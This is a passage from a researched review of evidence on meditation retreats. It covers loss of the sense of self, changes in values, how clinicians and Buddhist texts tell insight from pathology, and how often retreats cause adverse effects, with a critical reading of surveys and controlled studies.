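Using experienced meditators as controls helps rule out the possibility that such people have these experiences all the time. However, Zanesco and colleagues describe the control group as similar in experience, not as randomly assigned. People who set aside a month for a retreat may be more open to mystical experiences, or at a point in their lives when they are looking for one. They also expect something to happen. The study is good evidence that these experiences are more common on retreats, but weaker evidence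 that the meditation itself causes them.

Retreatants also scored higher on noetic quality, the feeling that an experience has revealed a truth. If a month of meditation strengthens this feeling, its strength is a poor guide to whether a retreatant's conclusions are true.

Some meditators can deliberately dissolve their sense of a boundary around the self. In *Self-boundary dissolution in meditation*, meditators who did this found that their senses of location and agency also changed. A person who intends to dissolve only the boundary may therefore affect these other senses too.

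### How attention might weaken the sense of self

Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, explain these changes with predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and learns from its errors. In simplified form, the account goes like this:

1. When someone decides to lift a hand, the brain predicts how this will feel. If the sensations match the prediction, the brain treats the movement as its own doing.
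2. From many such matches it builds up a general model of what it wants and what it can bring about, from taking a step to catching a train. The sense of being a self comes from this model. Good and bad feelings track how well things are going compared with what the brain expected.
3. A meditator resolves to watch the breath and not to act on anything else. An itch appears, together with an urge to scratch, and the meditator observes both until they fade.
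4. After a great deal of this, the brain has plenty of evidence that urges, feelings and thoughts come and go without anyone doing anything. It stops treating them as the work of a self, and they begin to feel like events that merely happen.

Deane and colleagues think that meditation usually increases a person's control. Someone who can leave an itch alone has learned to turn down the importance of a goal, which may be why experienced meditators often feel calm. They think depersonalization comes from the opposite experience. When a person is in severe pain or terror and nothing they do helps, the brain infers that it cannot control anything and shuts down the feelings that would normally prompt action. Meditation could also cause this if someone keeps their attention on an overwhelming memory while practising not reacting to it, which Deane and colleagues compare to "psychological self-torture".

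The part of this account about movement has good experimental support. Researchers have found that the brain dampens sensations produced by a person's own movements, which is why people usually can't tickle themselves. Deane and colleagues call their account of the self "a theoretical proposal". Other researchers have used a computer model to show that part of it can work in principle, but they report no experiment that tracks the proposed steps in meditators. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* (Prest and Berryman, 2026) offers a newer proposal of the same general kind, in which repeatedly letting go of mental tension weakens the brain's more abstract beliefs.

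In the survey by Pons and colleagues, the meditation group and the depersonalization group did not differ significantly in emotional numbing. They should have differed if meditators keep their feelings while people with depersonalization lose them. The meditation group may have included people with healthy loss of self and people with unhealthy loss of self, since it took in anyone whose experiences resembled depersonalization. But the division between the two needs better evidence than it has.

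Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues (2022), in *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, suggest almost the reverse mechanism, in which too much self-monitoring leads to depersonalization. A runner who wants to catch a ball has to ignore their own legs. On this view, if the brain stops ignoring signals from the body, attention shifts from the world to the self, and the person begins to feel like an observer of their own actions. Patients with depersonalization do often check their inner states and brood over questions such as "Who am I?", and some studies have found that they process touch unusually. But anyone who suddenly felt unreal might start asking such questions, so the brooding could be a result of the condition. Ciaunica and colleagues say the specific mechanism is still an open question, and their evidence is about patients, not retreatants.

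### Forming judgments without a sense of agency

A person who feels no boundary between themselves and an object, such as a rake, may still be able to judge whether a city should build a dam. Losing the sense of agency over one's thoughts, or of owning them, seems more serious. To reach a judgment, someone has to choose which considerations to pursue and decide when they have thought enough. They then have to treat the conclusion as their own, so that they defend it against bad arguments and give it up in response to good ones. If thoughts just seem to happen, the person may have no particular reason to stand by one rather than another.

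The woman on the staircase had problems like this. During her retreat she forgot her own name, and she later said she could not gain control over her will. When other people said they liked a certain ice cream, she wondered how they could know, and at that time she could not have said which flavour she preferred. This matters for Christiano's 2012 proposal, which depends on what a person values at the end of a long deliberation.

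The mother who felt stuck outside her body is a subtler case. She said her mind worked "okay, not great". She still put her children to bed and kissed them goodnight, but she felt nothing for them. She could probably have answered a factual question sensibly, but if someone had asked her that year how much family ties matter, she would have had to rely on her memory of caring.

Other changes could impair judgment more directly. In the 2017 study, 33% of practitioners described changes in executive functioning, such as trouble concentrating or remembering, and 12% described perceiving things without the concepts that normally give them meaning.

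Identifying less with one's thoughts can also be an advantage. One woman saw on a retreat that her ideas about herself and the world were "just thoughts arising in this space", and felt immensely free. Pons and colleagues note that stepping back from one's thoughts is an effective way to reduce depression and anxiety. Someone who does not identify with an opinion may also find it easier to abandon when it turns out to be wrong. The ability to identify with one's thoughts again when needed probably matters most.

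People with depersonalization usually still know what is real, so they could in principle warn others that something has gone wrong, but they would do so only if they saw the experience as a problem. One man in the Varieties study described himself as "kind of doing its own thing" for most of the day, with only a little sense of control. He concluded that he was starting to understand the teaching of no-self.

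## Do retreats change what people value and who they think they are?

Whether that man was gaining insight or becoming ill depends partly on what he wanted from life afterward. People can also come home from a retreat with different aims but an ordinary sense of self. Researchers have studied such changes in aims much less than distress, and most of the evidence is meditators' accounts of their own pasts.

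### What meditators say has changed

Among the 60 practitioners in the Varieties study, 78% described a change in motivation or goals, and only fear was more common. Lindahl and colleagues also recorded a changed worldview in 48%, which could mean a new idea of what the self or reality is, or confusion about either. Doubt, faith, trust or commitment changed for 40%, and 22% described a change in the narrative self.

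Since 78% reported changed goals and 22% reported a changed narrative self, at least 56% reported new goals without reporting a new account of who they were. The true overlap may be larger, because the interviewers did not ask directly about the self. But people can apparently start wanting different things without feeling that they have become someone else. If so, asking people whether they are still themselves is a poor way to find out whether they still care about the same things.

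The 78% figure covers any change in motivation or goal-directed behaviour, whatever its direction, so it would include both a lawyer who no longer wanted to become a partner and a nun who became keener on her practice. A separate 18% lost the desire for things they used to enjoy, or the drive to pursue goals at all, and Lindahl and colleagues count both as impairing. Some of the other changes may have been improvements.

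Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*, interviewed 13 meditators about such changes in more detail. They chose people who scored high on two questionnaires, one on the intensity of their meditation experiences and one on how central an event had become to their identity. All 13 described a changed self and a changed relation to the world, but the selection excluded people without such a change. Only seven had ever been on a retreat. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing how a new outlook takes shape than for showing how common it is after a retreat.

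A man whom Wood and colleagues call Lawson grew up in an atheist family. Seeing *The Matrix* as a child made him wonder whether he could trust his senses. Years later, in silent meditation, he looked at the trees and the river and felt a joy that seemed divine to him. He now believes that the ground of reality is trustworthy, and he understands this through "unfathomability", a concept he found in a book by a Buddhist author. He doesn't think he would talk to his family about it.

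Another man, Diego, had never been on a retreat. While meditating at home, he felt his self disappearing, and it was the most terrifying moment of his life. He later came to think that love requires a willingness to sacrifice one's own identity. When he felt his self disappear again, he was at peace, and he now intends to live by what he learned. His idea about love seems to have changed how the experience felt, and the experience then convinced him that the idea was true.

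Most of the others also worked out what had happened to them gradually, with help from friends, books, science and religious teachings. So even when meditation starts a change in someone's values, the people they talk to may have a large influence on what those values become.

### Comparisons with people who stayed at home

*Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* (Montero-Marin, Puebla-Guedea and colleagues, 2016) compared 19 people on a silent Vipassana retreat in a Spanish monastery with 19 matched controls who kept up their usual 40 to 50 minutes of meditation a day. The retreatants meditated for eight or nine hours a day and spent the middle two weeks practising alone in their rooms. Both groups filled in the same questionnaires before and after the month, and three personality traits changed differently in the two groups.

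| Trait | Retreatants, before and after | Controls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness (accepting and identifying with others) | 30.4 → 32.3 | 30.3 → 28.5 |
| Self-directedness (related to purpose and discipline) | 20.0 → 16.2 | 21.0 → 20.3 |
| Reward dependence (needing others' approval) | 21.9 → 19.0 | 23.0 → 23.3 |

Montero-Marin and colleagues tested 23 outcomes, so one or two could easily have reached the usual threshold for significance by chance. These three results are strong enough that they are probably not due to chance. But almost half of the difference in cooperativeness arose because the controls became less cooperative. Nobody has suggested why a month of ordinary life would do this, so the retreat's real effect on cooperativeness is probably smaller than the comparison implies.

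The fall in self-directedness came almost entirely from the retreatants, who lost 19% of their starting score. Montero-Marin and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that people need purpose and discipline to commit to a month in a monastery, but not at the end of a month without responsibilities. They add that the final scores were not low enough to indicate aimlessness.

That may be the whole explanation, but another of their results suggests a different one. Among the 38 people, those who gained most in non-attachment tended to lose most in self-directedness. Non-attachment means not being fixed on particular ideas or objects and feeling no internal pressure to get, keep or change things. A person who feels less pressure to change things might well score lower on a scale of purposefulness, and a Vipassana teacher could consider this a success. If lack of responsibility was the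 cause, the scores should have recovered soon after people went back to work. Nobody knows whether they did, because the retreatants returned their last questionnaires within 48 hours.

In *Changes in self-concept, ego defense mechanisms, and religiosity*, Emavardhana and Tori (1997) studied two groups of young Thais (222 and 216 people, with an average age of about 18) who went on silent seven-day retreats in Bangkok. They compared them with 281 others of similar age and education. By the end, the retreatants had higher self-esteem and a more favourable view of themselves in almost every respect. They also gave more definite answers about what they were like, even though the practice is meant to loosen the idea of a fixed self.

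The students' Buddhist belief rose much more than their self-esteem. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, going on the retreat explains about 17% of the differences in belief that remain after accounting for starting scores, and less than 2% of those in self-esteem. Students whose belief rose more also tended to gain more self-esteem, with a correlation of 0.44. Perhaps the students felt better about themselves because they had become better Buddhists by their own standards.

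Emavardhana and Tori acknowledge that the students probably expected the retreat to benefit them and felt some pressure to change in the approved way. The setting could have raised some scores by itself. For example, one item on the belief scale was about observing the five precepts, the basic Buddhist rules of conduct, and someone who had just spent a week in a religious centre could agree with it more strongly without any change of conviction. The students answered on the last day, before the final communal meal. Emavardhana and Tori thought the changes would probably last, partly because the questionnaires give stable scores when people take them twice. But stable scores in people who have not been on a retreat do not show how long a retreat's effects last.

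A dissertation on meditators at the Insight Meditation Society, an American retreat centre, found that neither three-month nor two-week retreats significantly changed how people described themselves when asked who they were. It studied 20 people on a three-month retreat and 33 on two-week retreats in 1979 and 1980. Most of their answers were abstract and did not mention roles or character traits. This suggests that they already accepted the teaching of no-self, so there may have been little left to change.

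Yet the three-month group did change their minds about what was worth having. They moved from a romantic idea of love toward selfless compassion for everyone, cared less about work and material success, and thought more favourably of the idea of reincarnation. These are close to changes in values, and they appeared in people whose self-descriptions stayed the same, which fits the pattern in the Varieties interviews. Both groups also idealized their teachers, and the dissertation suggests that this relationship may explain personality change as well as meditation does.

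Some retreats probably shift what people want, roughly in the direction of the teaching, but it is unclear how large the shift is or how much of it remains after a year. Personality scales and self-esteem scores measure values only indirectly. None of this research asked people before and after a retreat to choose between, say, their career, their family and their practice, and neither controlled study tested anyone more than two days after the retreat.

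### How clinicians tell illness from progress

If someone comes home from a retreat caring less about work, whether the change counts as damage or insight depends on the significance that they or their community give it.

The main strength of the clinical approach is that it doesn't require clinicians to know whether the self exists. They can ask whether a person is suffering, can work and look after themselves, and can still doubt what they believe. The *DSM-5*, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, already takes a similar approach to meditation. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) explains that the manual tells clinicians not to diagnose a disorder when people deliberately bring on depersonalization as part of a meditative practice. The manual adds that some people later lose control of these states and come to fear them.

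Lindahl and colleagues studied the Varieties interviews to see how meditators and their teachers make the same judgment, and found eleven criteria. Several are ones a psychiatrist would use, such as distress, functional impairment, duration and control. Another is whether the person keeps a critical attitude to the experience. Others depend on the setting, including whether the experience began on a retreat, whether it fits the community's beliefs, and whether the teacher has the skill to handle it. In many cases the teachers cared less about whether an experience was religious or pathological than about whether the student needed help.

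Clinicians can use such criteria without being hostile to religion. Pawan Sharma, a doctor born in Nepal, says that "delusion is delusion" anywhere in the world. But if someone in a Nepali temple seemed to be briefly possessed by a demon, he would not treat them as mentally ill, because people there regard this as fairly normal.

Researchers have rarely followed people over time to check whether such criteria predict who gets better. The criteria also work much better for detecting illness than for judging a change in values.

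### Buddhist texts on meditation gone wrong

Buddhist teachers might object that this approach takes the ordinary self as the standard of health. *The roles and impacts of worldviews in the context of meditation-related challenges* (Lindahl, Palitsky and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the main purpose of Buddhist meditation is arguably to change the practitioner's view from wrong to right. On this account, people begin in a basic ignorance that keeps them craving and suffering, so their first reaction to a new outlook should carry little weight, just as a smoker's craving is poor evidence about whether quitting was a good idea.

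Wood and colleagues point out that psychologists usually think a healthy self is stable and clearly defined, while traditional mindfulness is meant to take apart a false sense of self. The fall in self-directedness on the Spanish retreat could therefore look like a loss by the psychologists' standard and a gain by the traditional one.

Buddhists have not accepted every strange result as progress. In the Theravāda tradition, meditators expect to pass through the "corruptions of insight", blissful and euphoric states that people tend to mistake for real insight because they feel so good and convincing. A modern retreatant who reported overwhelming joy and certainty would worry a well-trained Theravāda teacher, but would score very well on a well-being questionnaire.

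The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra* describes its fifty deceptive states in a similar way. In one passage that Solomonova and colleagues quote, a meditator feels such dread that he seems to be sitting on a hot iron bed, and he wants to die. The text calls this state "harmless if he knows the cause", but says that if he takes it for a saintly state, a demon of anxiety will control his mind and he may cut himself or flee to the mountains. On this account, how a meditator interprets the experience can determine whether it harms him.

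*Meditation Sickness* (2026), a sourcebook edited by the scholar C. Pierce Salguero, collects many more such warnings. According to a review in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, they describe problems ranging from itchy palms and digestive trouble to falsely believing one has reached enlightenment. The sixth-century Chinese master Zhiyi blamed such illnesses on causes including poor diet, incorrect practice, demons and karma. The Japanese writer Kurata Hyakuzō, however, regarded his own insomnia, confusion and obsessive thoughts as blessings on the way to enlightenment.

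In one of the oldest stories in the collection, the Buddha tells newly ordained monks to meditate on the impurity of the human body. They take this so far that some kill themselves or ask a layman to kill them. When the Buddha finds out, he teaches mindfulness of breathing, which includes experiences of joy and gladness. The story shows that early Buddhists thought a meditator could follow an approved instruction, sincerely come to hold a new value, and be badly wrong. Because it is scripture, it is not evidence that the deaths happened.

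The strongest Buddhist position is therefore that insight can overturn what a person used to care about, but most of what feels like insight isn't, and a student needs an experienced teacher to tell the difference. Teachers disagree, though. Some Tibetan lineages cultivate bliss, clarity and freedom from concepts as signs of progress, while teachers in other contexts dismiss the same states as hindrances. A teacher can also misjudge a student's experience, as happened to the woman on the emptiness retreat. Distress is no more reliable as a guide, because some communities see it as a necessary stage, as Tricycle's *A Place to Land* notes.

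### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul has given a reason to doubt that the earlier self can judge at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not learn any other way and change what they care about most. The standard example is having a first child. People without children cannot know what being a parent will be like for them, and if they have a child, they will judge the result by preferences they formed by becoming parents.

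In another of Paul's examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, though they admit you cannot understand this while you are human. Their advice is hard to judge because they have experience you lack, but becoming vampires is also what made them like being vampires.

Wood and colleagues apply Paul's account to intense meditation experiences, and it fits retreats well. Someone who lives for their career can imagine not caring about promotion, but will probably imagine it as a sort of defeat, because that is how it looks to a person who cares. Their objection to the change might only reflect their inexperience. Paul's account implies that a person cannot compare the two lives in advance from a neutral position, but it does not imply that the new values are better.

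Paul suggests that people can rationally choose such an experience if they want to discover who they would become. That reason could justify booking a three-month retreat, but it is much less help to someone who plans to learn what a person values now by letting them think for a very long time. If the thinking is transformative, the answer may describe values that the thinking created.

Wood and colleagues also point out that a transformative experience may teach someone what something is like without supporting any particular claim about the world. One of their interviewees, Dorothy, became convinced that her father's soul had survived his death, while another, Alexander, concluded that humans have no soul. Both may have learned something from their experiences, but at least one of them is wrong about souls.

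### Four ways to judge a change

A meditator's job plan that collapsed at the end of a retreat is a good test case. The meditator, quoted by Solomonova and colleagues, had expected each step to lead to the next, but later called the plan "so totally off what would have really worked in reality".

Checking for functional impairment would not have caught this mistake, because nothing in the account suggests that the meditator couldn't eat, sleep, follow the timetable or talk sensibly to a teacher. Impairment is a good test for the worst cases, such as the people who ended up in hospital, and an outsider can often see it when the person cannot. But it misses a healthy person with a bad idea, and it can count a good change as a bad one. Lindahl and colleagues defined impairment in 2017 as difficulty engaging in one's usual activities, so someone who has decided that their usual activities are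 a waste of time may look impaired. It helps to ask whether they could go back to those activities if they chose to. The mother who felt nothing for her children could not choose to feel something for them, whereas a monk who gave up a career in banking may still be able to do his old job.

One way to judge a change is to ask whether the person would have approved of it beforehand, which is useful because the retreat had not yet affected their judgment. The Thai students had applied to go on a Buddhist retreat, and most would presumably have been pleased to hear that their faith would grow. Lawson's case is harder. As a boy in an atheist family, he might have been dismayed to learn that he would one day believe in something divine. But his dismay would not have shown that the belief was a symptom, because if earlier disapproval were decisive, nobody could ever learn that their values were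 mistaken.

In a better version, the earlier self judges the method, not the conclusion. Most people would agree in advance to respect a view they reached after hearing the best objections and sleeping properly, but few would agree to respect whatever they came to believe after eight days of pushing themselves as hard as they could. The man who thought his retreat was a "set-up" would surely have refused in advance to trust a theory in which the offer of a hospital bed was part of the plot. This version avoids much of Paul's problem because people can judge a method without knowing what it will be like to hold the values it produces, though they can still misjudge a method they have never tried.

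The job plan failed the test of surviving the return to ordinary life. It failed immediately, before anyone at work could object, so the change of setting or mental state was enough. Ordinary life is better at exposing practical mistakes than mistaken values, because a workplace can show whether a plan is workable. If someone comes home believing that friendship is a form of attachment and that they should give it up, nothing that happens at the office will prove them wrong.

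Changes can also disappear for reasons unrelated to whether they were good. Someone who decides on a retreat to be more patient with their children may go back to shouting within a week because they are tired. In the Varieties study, 47% of practitioners had trouble with the transition out of retreat or intensive practice, when changes that had caused no difficulty there became a problem at work or with family. Bad ideas can last too, as they did for most of the people in that study with delusion-like ideas, who still had them outside formal practice. Returning home is probably most informative when the people there knew the person before and do not share the retreat's beliefs.

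That leaves the person's own verdict afterwards. It deserves some weight, because only they have lived with both sets of values. But their verdict can depend on when they are asked, as the job plan shows. The meditator endorsed the plan completely on the last day of the retreat and rejected it a little later. Anyone who asked on that last day would have got the wrong answer, stated with great confidence. Both controlled studies collected most or all of their answers at about the end of the retreat.

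Waiting longer does not entirely solve the problem, because the experience may have changed the standards by which the person judges it. The monks in the scripture endorsed their new values so firmly that they wanted to die and asked for help. The man who felt an "energy" nearly walk him off a balcony has had years to reconsider, and he says the experience has "changed everything" for the better, but his lasting approval does not show that something with its own will is moving his body.

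Other people also influence how practitioners judge an episode. Solomonova and colleagues found that practitioners often revised their view after talking to teachers, psychiatrists or others. Their appraisals did not depend only on how severe or long the episode was, and they sometimes gave a religious meaning to long, distressing experiences. A practitioner who later approves of an episode may therefore be reporting what their community thinks.

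A hypothetical example shows how little approval can prove. Suppose that half of all changes on retreats are insights and half are damage, and that a year later 95% of people with an insight approve of it, while 80% of people with damaged values approve of those too because the damage affects their judgment. A person's approval then raises the chance that they had an insight only from 50% to 54%. Regret is much more informative, since only 20% of people who come to reject the change had an insight. Whatever the exact figures, as long as people with damaged values usually approve of them, approval is weak evidence of insight and regret is fairly strong evidence of damage.

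Even people who look back carefully and sceptically may be unable to decide whether an experience was an insight or a symptom. The man with bipolar disorder who returned to Zen after 25 years once believed that a famous teacher had chosen him as his successor, and he now calls this a manic delusion without hesitation. In the same period, he felt the boundary between himself and the world change. He had never known this in mania, and it resembled descriptions of satori, a Zen term for awakening. He still finds it hard to say whether it was a genuine insight or part of the illness.

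## How often does harm occur, and does the retreat cause it?

Researchers have asked thousands of meditators about adverse effects, and the share who report one ranges from under 4% to 78%. Differences in wording and definitions explain much of this range. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a serious breakdown on a ten-day course, which is what someone deciding whether to book one would want to know.

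### Why the surveys disagree

The two most useful surveys recruited ordinary Americans online. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, questioned 434 people who had tried meditation at least once. Van Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, questioned 886 meditators and used quotas to include many experienced ones.

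| | Goldberg and colleagues | Van Dam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to one question about difficult experiences | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| At least one item on a symptom checklist | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| Any functional impairment | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Had ever been on a retreat | 6.9% | 28.1% |

Both teams asked whether meditation had led to "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences, and just under a third of people said yes each time. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser et al., 2019) cites two earlier surveys that also used a single question and found rates of 25% and 32%. Answers to this kind of question seem fairly stable.

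Checklists give higher figures that vary much more. The 2021 and 2025 surveys used versions of the same list, which covers symptoms such as anxiety and reliving bad memories. In 2021, respondents reported how long each symptom had lasted, and the shortest option after "never" was a few days to a week. In 2025, they rated how strong each symptom was, and anything from "slight" upward counted. Someone who once felt slightly anxious for an hour after meditating would count in the 2025 survey but might well have ticked "never" in the 2021 one.

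Van Dam and colleagues also report that 58.4% had an adverse effect according to a newer questionnaire. *Development and Validation of the Inventory of Meditation Experiences (IME)* (2024), which describes the same 886 people, explains that this figure counts everyone who had, at least slightly, any of the ten "disabling" experiences among the questionnaire's 30 items. The most common, at 31%, was finding it hard to connect with others or socialize. Also, 18% had lost the drive to pursue goals they used to find meaningful, which is the kind of change that matters most for a plan built on somebody's values. But 71% said they had become deeply aware of their purpose, goals or priorities, and 94% had at least one of the ten "enabling" experiences.

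A checklist reminds people of experiences they would otherwise forget to mention, but it also picks up some that hardly matter to them. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (2026) reports two trials of a meditation app. In the second, 166 of 396 people ticked at least one item on the symptom checklist, but only 73 of the 166 found any of these experiences distressing.

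The figures fall quickly as the definition of harm gets stricter. Among the 1,370 regular meditators surveyed for *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, 22% reported a particularly unpleasant experience and 13% had one that the researchers classed as adverse. Of the 434 meditators in the 2021 survey, 46 reported some impairment, but only one called it severe and five said it lasted a month or more. Those five are 1.2% of the group, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.7%.

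News reports and later papers often quote a different number, 8.3%, from *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 83 studies. This average combines very different rates from experiments (3.7%) and observational studies (33.2%). Clinical trials have to report deaths, hospital admissions and other serious events, but not a panic attack or a bad week, so Farias and colleagues think trials probably miss many adverse events. Lindahl and colleagues note that more than three quarters of meditation studies do not actively check for adverse effects.

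The observational figure has the opposite problem. In Meditation Research's *Can meditation lead to harm?*, the psychologist Peter Malinowski critiques the review by tracing some of its numbers to their sources. One was a survey of HIV patients in which 63% of those who meditated reported side effects, including rashes, diarrhoea and liver problems, but so did 51% of those who did not. Another was a trial with five adverse events among 108 people who learned to meditate. The review left out the ten events in the control group, where the rate was higher. Malinowski also points out that the 8.3% figure has no time window, so it could be the risk from one guided video or from a lifetime of practice. An average across studies this different is a poor estimate of either.

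### A lifetime figure is not a risk per retreat

Participants in the 2025 survey had been meditating for eight years on average, between four and five times a week, or about 1,900 sessions each. If every session contributed equally to their 9.1% lifetime chance of impairment, the risk would be about 1 in 20,000 per session. The risk surely varies, and a day on a Goenka course may be far more dangerous than a twenty-minute session. But participants could report impairment from any point in their lives, so the total does not show how much of it occurred on retreats. Even if all of it did, and everyone had been on ten retreats, the risk per retreat would be just under 1%.

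The 2021 survey included only 30 people who had been on a residential retreat. By a rough calculation from the published correlation, about seven of them (23%) had experienced some impairment, compared with about 39 of the other 404 (10%). The difference was no longer statistically significant after Goldberg and colleagues corrected for the number of associations they had tested. If the calculation is right, most of the people with an impairment had never been on a retreat, and the seven who had may have developed theirs elsewhere.

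Van Dam and colleagues studied more retreatants and found a clearer pattern. People who had been on retreats reported more unusual experiences and more adverse effects, even after the analysis controlled for psychological distress and unusual beliefs. A recent review, *Meditation-related psychological adverse effects, challenging, unpleasant, and negative experiences*, also links intensive practice to a higher incidence of problems.

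Retreats could well be the cause, but difficult experiences could also lead people to attend retreats. Someone who has a frightening experience while meditating at home may book a retreat because they want a teacher to explain it. Pons and colleagues found that a first episode of depersonalization often comes before any retreat. The same trait could also lead someone both to attend retreats and to have strange experiences. Baer and colleagues describe an early survey of 574 people who practised transcendental meditation, in which the more experienced meditators reported more symptoms but had also had more psychological problems before they started meditating.

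Another survey, of more than 3,000 people, found that retreats had little effect on how often people had altered states of consciousness through meditation, according to Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn't* (2025). Altered states include pleasant ones, so this does not directly contradict the 2025 result on adverse effects, but it does make it harder to treat retreat attendance as an established risk factor.

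In *Adverse effects of meditation*, Shapiro (1992) questioned 27 long-term meditators before and after a particular retreat, following them for six months. Seventeen reported at least one adverse effect, which some regarded as something to learn from. Two had what Shapiro called profound adverse effects, which Baer and colleagues explain were disorientation and depression bad enough to make both people stop meditating. Two in 27 is 7.4%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 24%. Shapiro also asked about effects from before the retreat, and had no control group to show how many long-term meditators become depressed in an ordinary six months.

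### People who quit, forget or blame the wrong thing

Shapiro's two worst cases would not appear in a survey of current meditators, because both people had stopped meditating. This selection bias probably makes surveys of regular meditators underestimate severe harm. Goldberg and colleagues reduced the problem by including anyone who had ever tried meditation, but someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is still unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. Surveys can also overestimate harm if people who had bad experiences are more eager to answer questions about them.

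Memory is unreliable too. A person's lifetime total of bad experiences can only rise, so people who have meditated for longer should report more of them. But in the sample of 886, people with more years of practice reported slightly fewer and weaker disabling experiences, and in the 2021 survey, older people reported fewer adverse effects than younger ones. Perhaps the long-term meditators had forgotten their early difficulties or had come to see them as progress. The people with the worst early difficulties may also have quit meditating, which would have made them less likely to be surveyed.

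People can remember a problem accurately and still be wrong about its cause. The second app trial provides a check on this because some users did almost no meditation. Sixteen people completed only the lessons, and 31 more did only an introductory meditation of about five minutes. These 47 reported adverse experiences about as often as everyone else, even though they were asked about things that had happened as a result of meditation. At least some people seem to have blamed meditation for problems they would have had that month anyway.

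This is good evidence that self-reported causes can be wrong, but weak evidence that meditation is harmless. With only 47 people in the smaller group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. It also excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or mania, and it tested a phone app, which is very different from ten hours a day in a meditation hall. Still, a person who becomes depressed a month after a retreat will naturally suspect the retreat, and a survey would record that suspicion as an adverse effect.

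### Six-day retreats with matched controls

The best evidence against the idea that retreats commonly cause harm comes from a study with a control group, *Peak Experiences During Insight Mindfulness Meditation Retreats* (Hadash, Veksler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 96 adults who had signed up for six-day Vipassana retreats. From 543 other recruits in the same community of meditators, they chose 47 controls similar to the retreatants in age and lifetime meditation experience. Both groups answered questions about the same list of unusual or intense experiences, the controls while going about their daily lives. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

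Seventeen experiences were more common on retreat. These were mainly pleasant, such as a deep and unusual peace or a sudden insight. Another 14, mostly unpleasant and including flashbacks and overwhelming sadness, occurred at similar rates in both groups. Two weeks later, the retreatants rated the effects of all the pleasant experiences and most of the unpleasant ones as more beneficial than harmful.

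People in the control group also had flashbacks, though they were at home without a meditation teacher. If the study had not included them, every flashback on the retreat would have looked like a result of the retreat. Hadash and colleagues conclude that intensive training of this kind may not contribute to unpleasant experiences, contrary to what researchers had inferred from surveys without controls.

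A 2025 preprint from the same project, *The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health*, compares 89 retreatants with 46 matched controls. Two weeks after the retreat, the retreatants had improved more in well-being, negative emotion, brooding and depression. The retreat accounted for about 4% to 8% of the differences between people on these measures, a modest effect but impressive for six days. The researchers also counted the people who had reliably deteriorated, meaning that their scores had worsened by more than the questionnaire's imprecision could explain. On each outcome, the proportion was no higher among retreatants than among controls. This was also true of people who had started with high levels of depression or anxiety.

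These results fit the wider research on benefits. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of traditional meditation retreats* (2016) found moderate to large average improvements in depression, anxiety and stress, although the retreats and study quality varied a lot.

This study gives good reason to reject the view that retreats make most people, or even a large minority, worse, but it is less informative about smaller risks. Both papers took their controls from a pool of 543 people in the same community and appear to describe the same retreatants, so they are better treated as one study than as two independent studies with matching results.

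The matching was also limited because the controls, though similar in age and experience, had not decided to spend a week in silence. People may put off a retreat when they feel fragile, in which case the retreatants were healthier from the start. Or they may book one when life is going badly, and then some would have felt better a few weeks later even without the retreat. Either kind of selection would make retreats look safer than they are.

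The comparison of unpleasant experiences was not very sensitive either. If a fifth of the controls had a given experience, about two fifths of the retreatants would have needed to have it for the study to reliably detect an increase. A smaller increase could have been reported as "similar rates". None of the 14 experiences was clearly more common on retreat, which is reassuring because a large general rise would probably have shown up in at least one.

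Six days may be too short for some of the worst outcomes. Several of the psychotic episodes described earlier began between the third and fifth days, so a six-day retreat could have triggered them. But the man who believed in the "set-up" fell ill around the eighth day, and the man in Nepal relapsed on the 16th. Both might have gone home from a six-day retreat in good health. A two-week follow-up is also too early to show whether a problem lasts for months, or whether someone who felt grateful for a painful experience still feels that way once they are back in their old routine.

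People who drop out matter more than usual when the harm is rare. The preprint has seven fewer retreatants than the 2024 paper, but only one fewer control. Those seven may only have missed a questionnaire, but if even one had become seriously ill, the estimate of harm would change considerably. Dropout is a common problem in retreat research. In *Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Frequency and Burden of Migraine*, a trial of a ten-day silent retreat, 22% of participants dropped out.

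### What a sample of 89 can rule out

Suppose that one retreatant in 100 has a severe episode, such as a psychosis or a suicide attempt. The chance that none of 89 people has one is then 0.99⁸⁹, or about 41%. So a study of this size would quite often find no severe episodes, even though a centre that takes 1,000 people a year could expect ten at that rate.

| True rate of severe episodes | Chance of seeing none in 89 people | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
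|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 2,995 |

If none of the 89 people had a severe episode, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3.4%. At that rate, a group of this size would have no cases about 5% of the time. The estimate comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of people. We could therefore fairly confidently rule out a rate of one in 20, but not one in 50. This assumes that the missing people had no severe episodes, and it applies only to similar retreats and retreatants.

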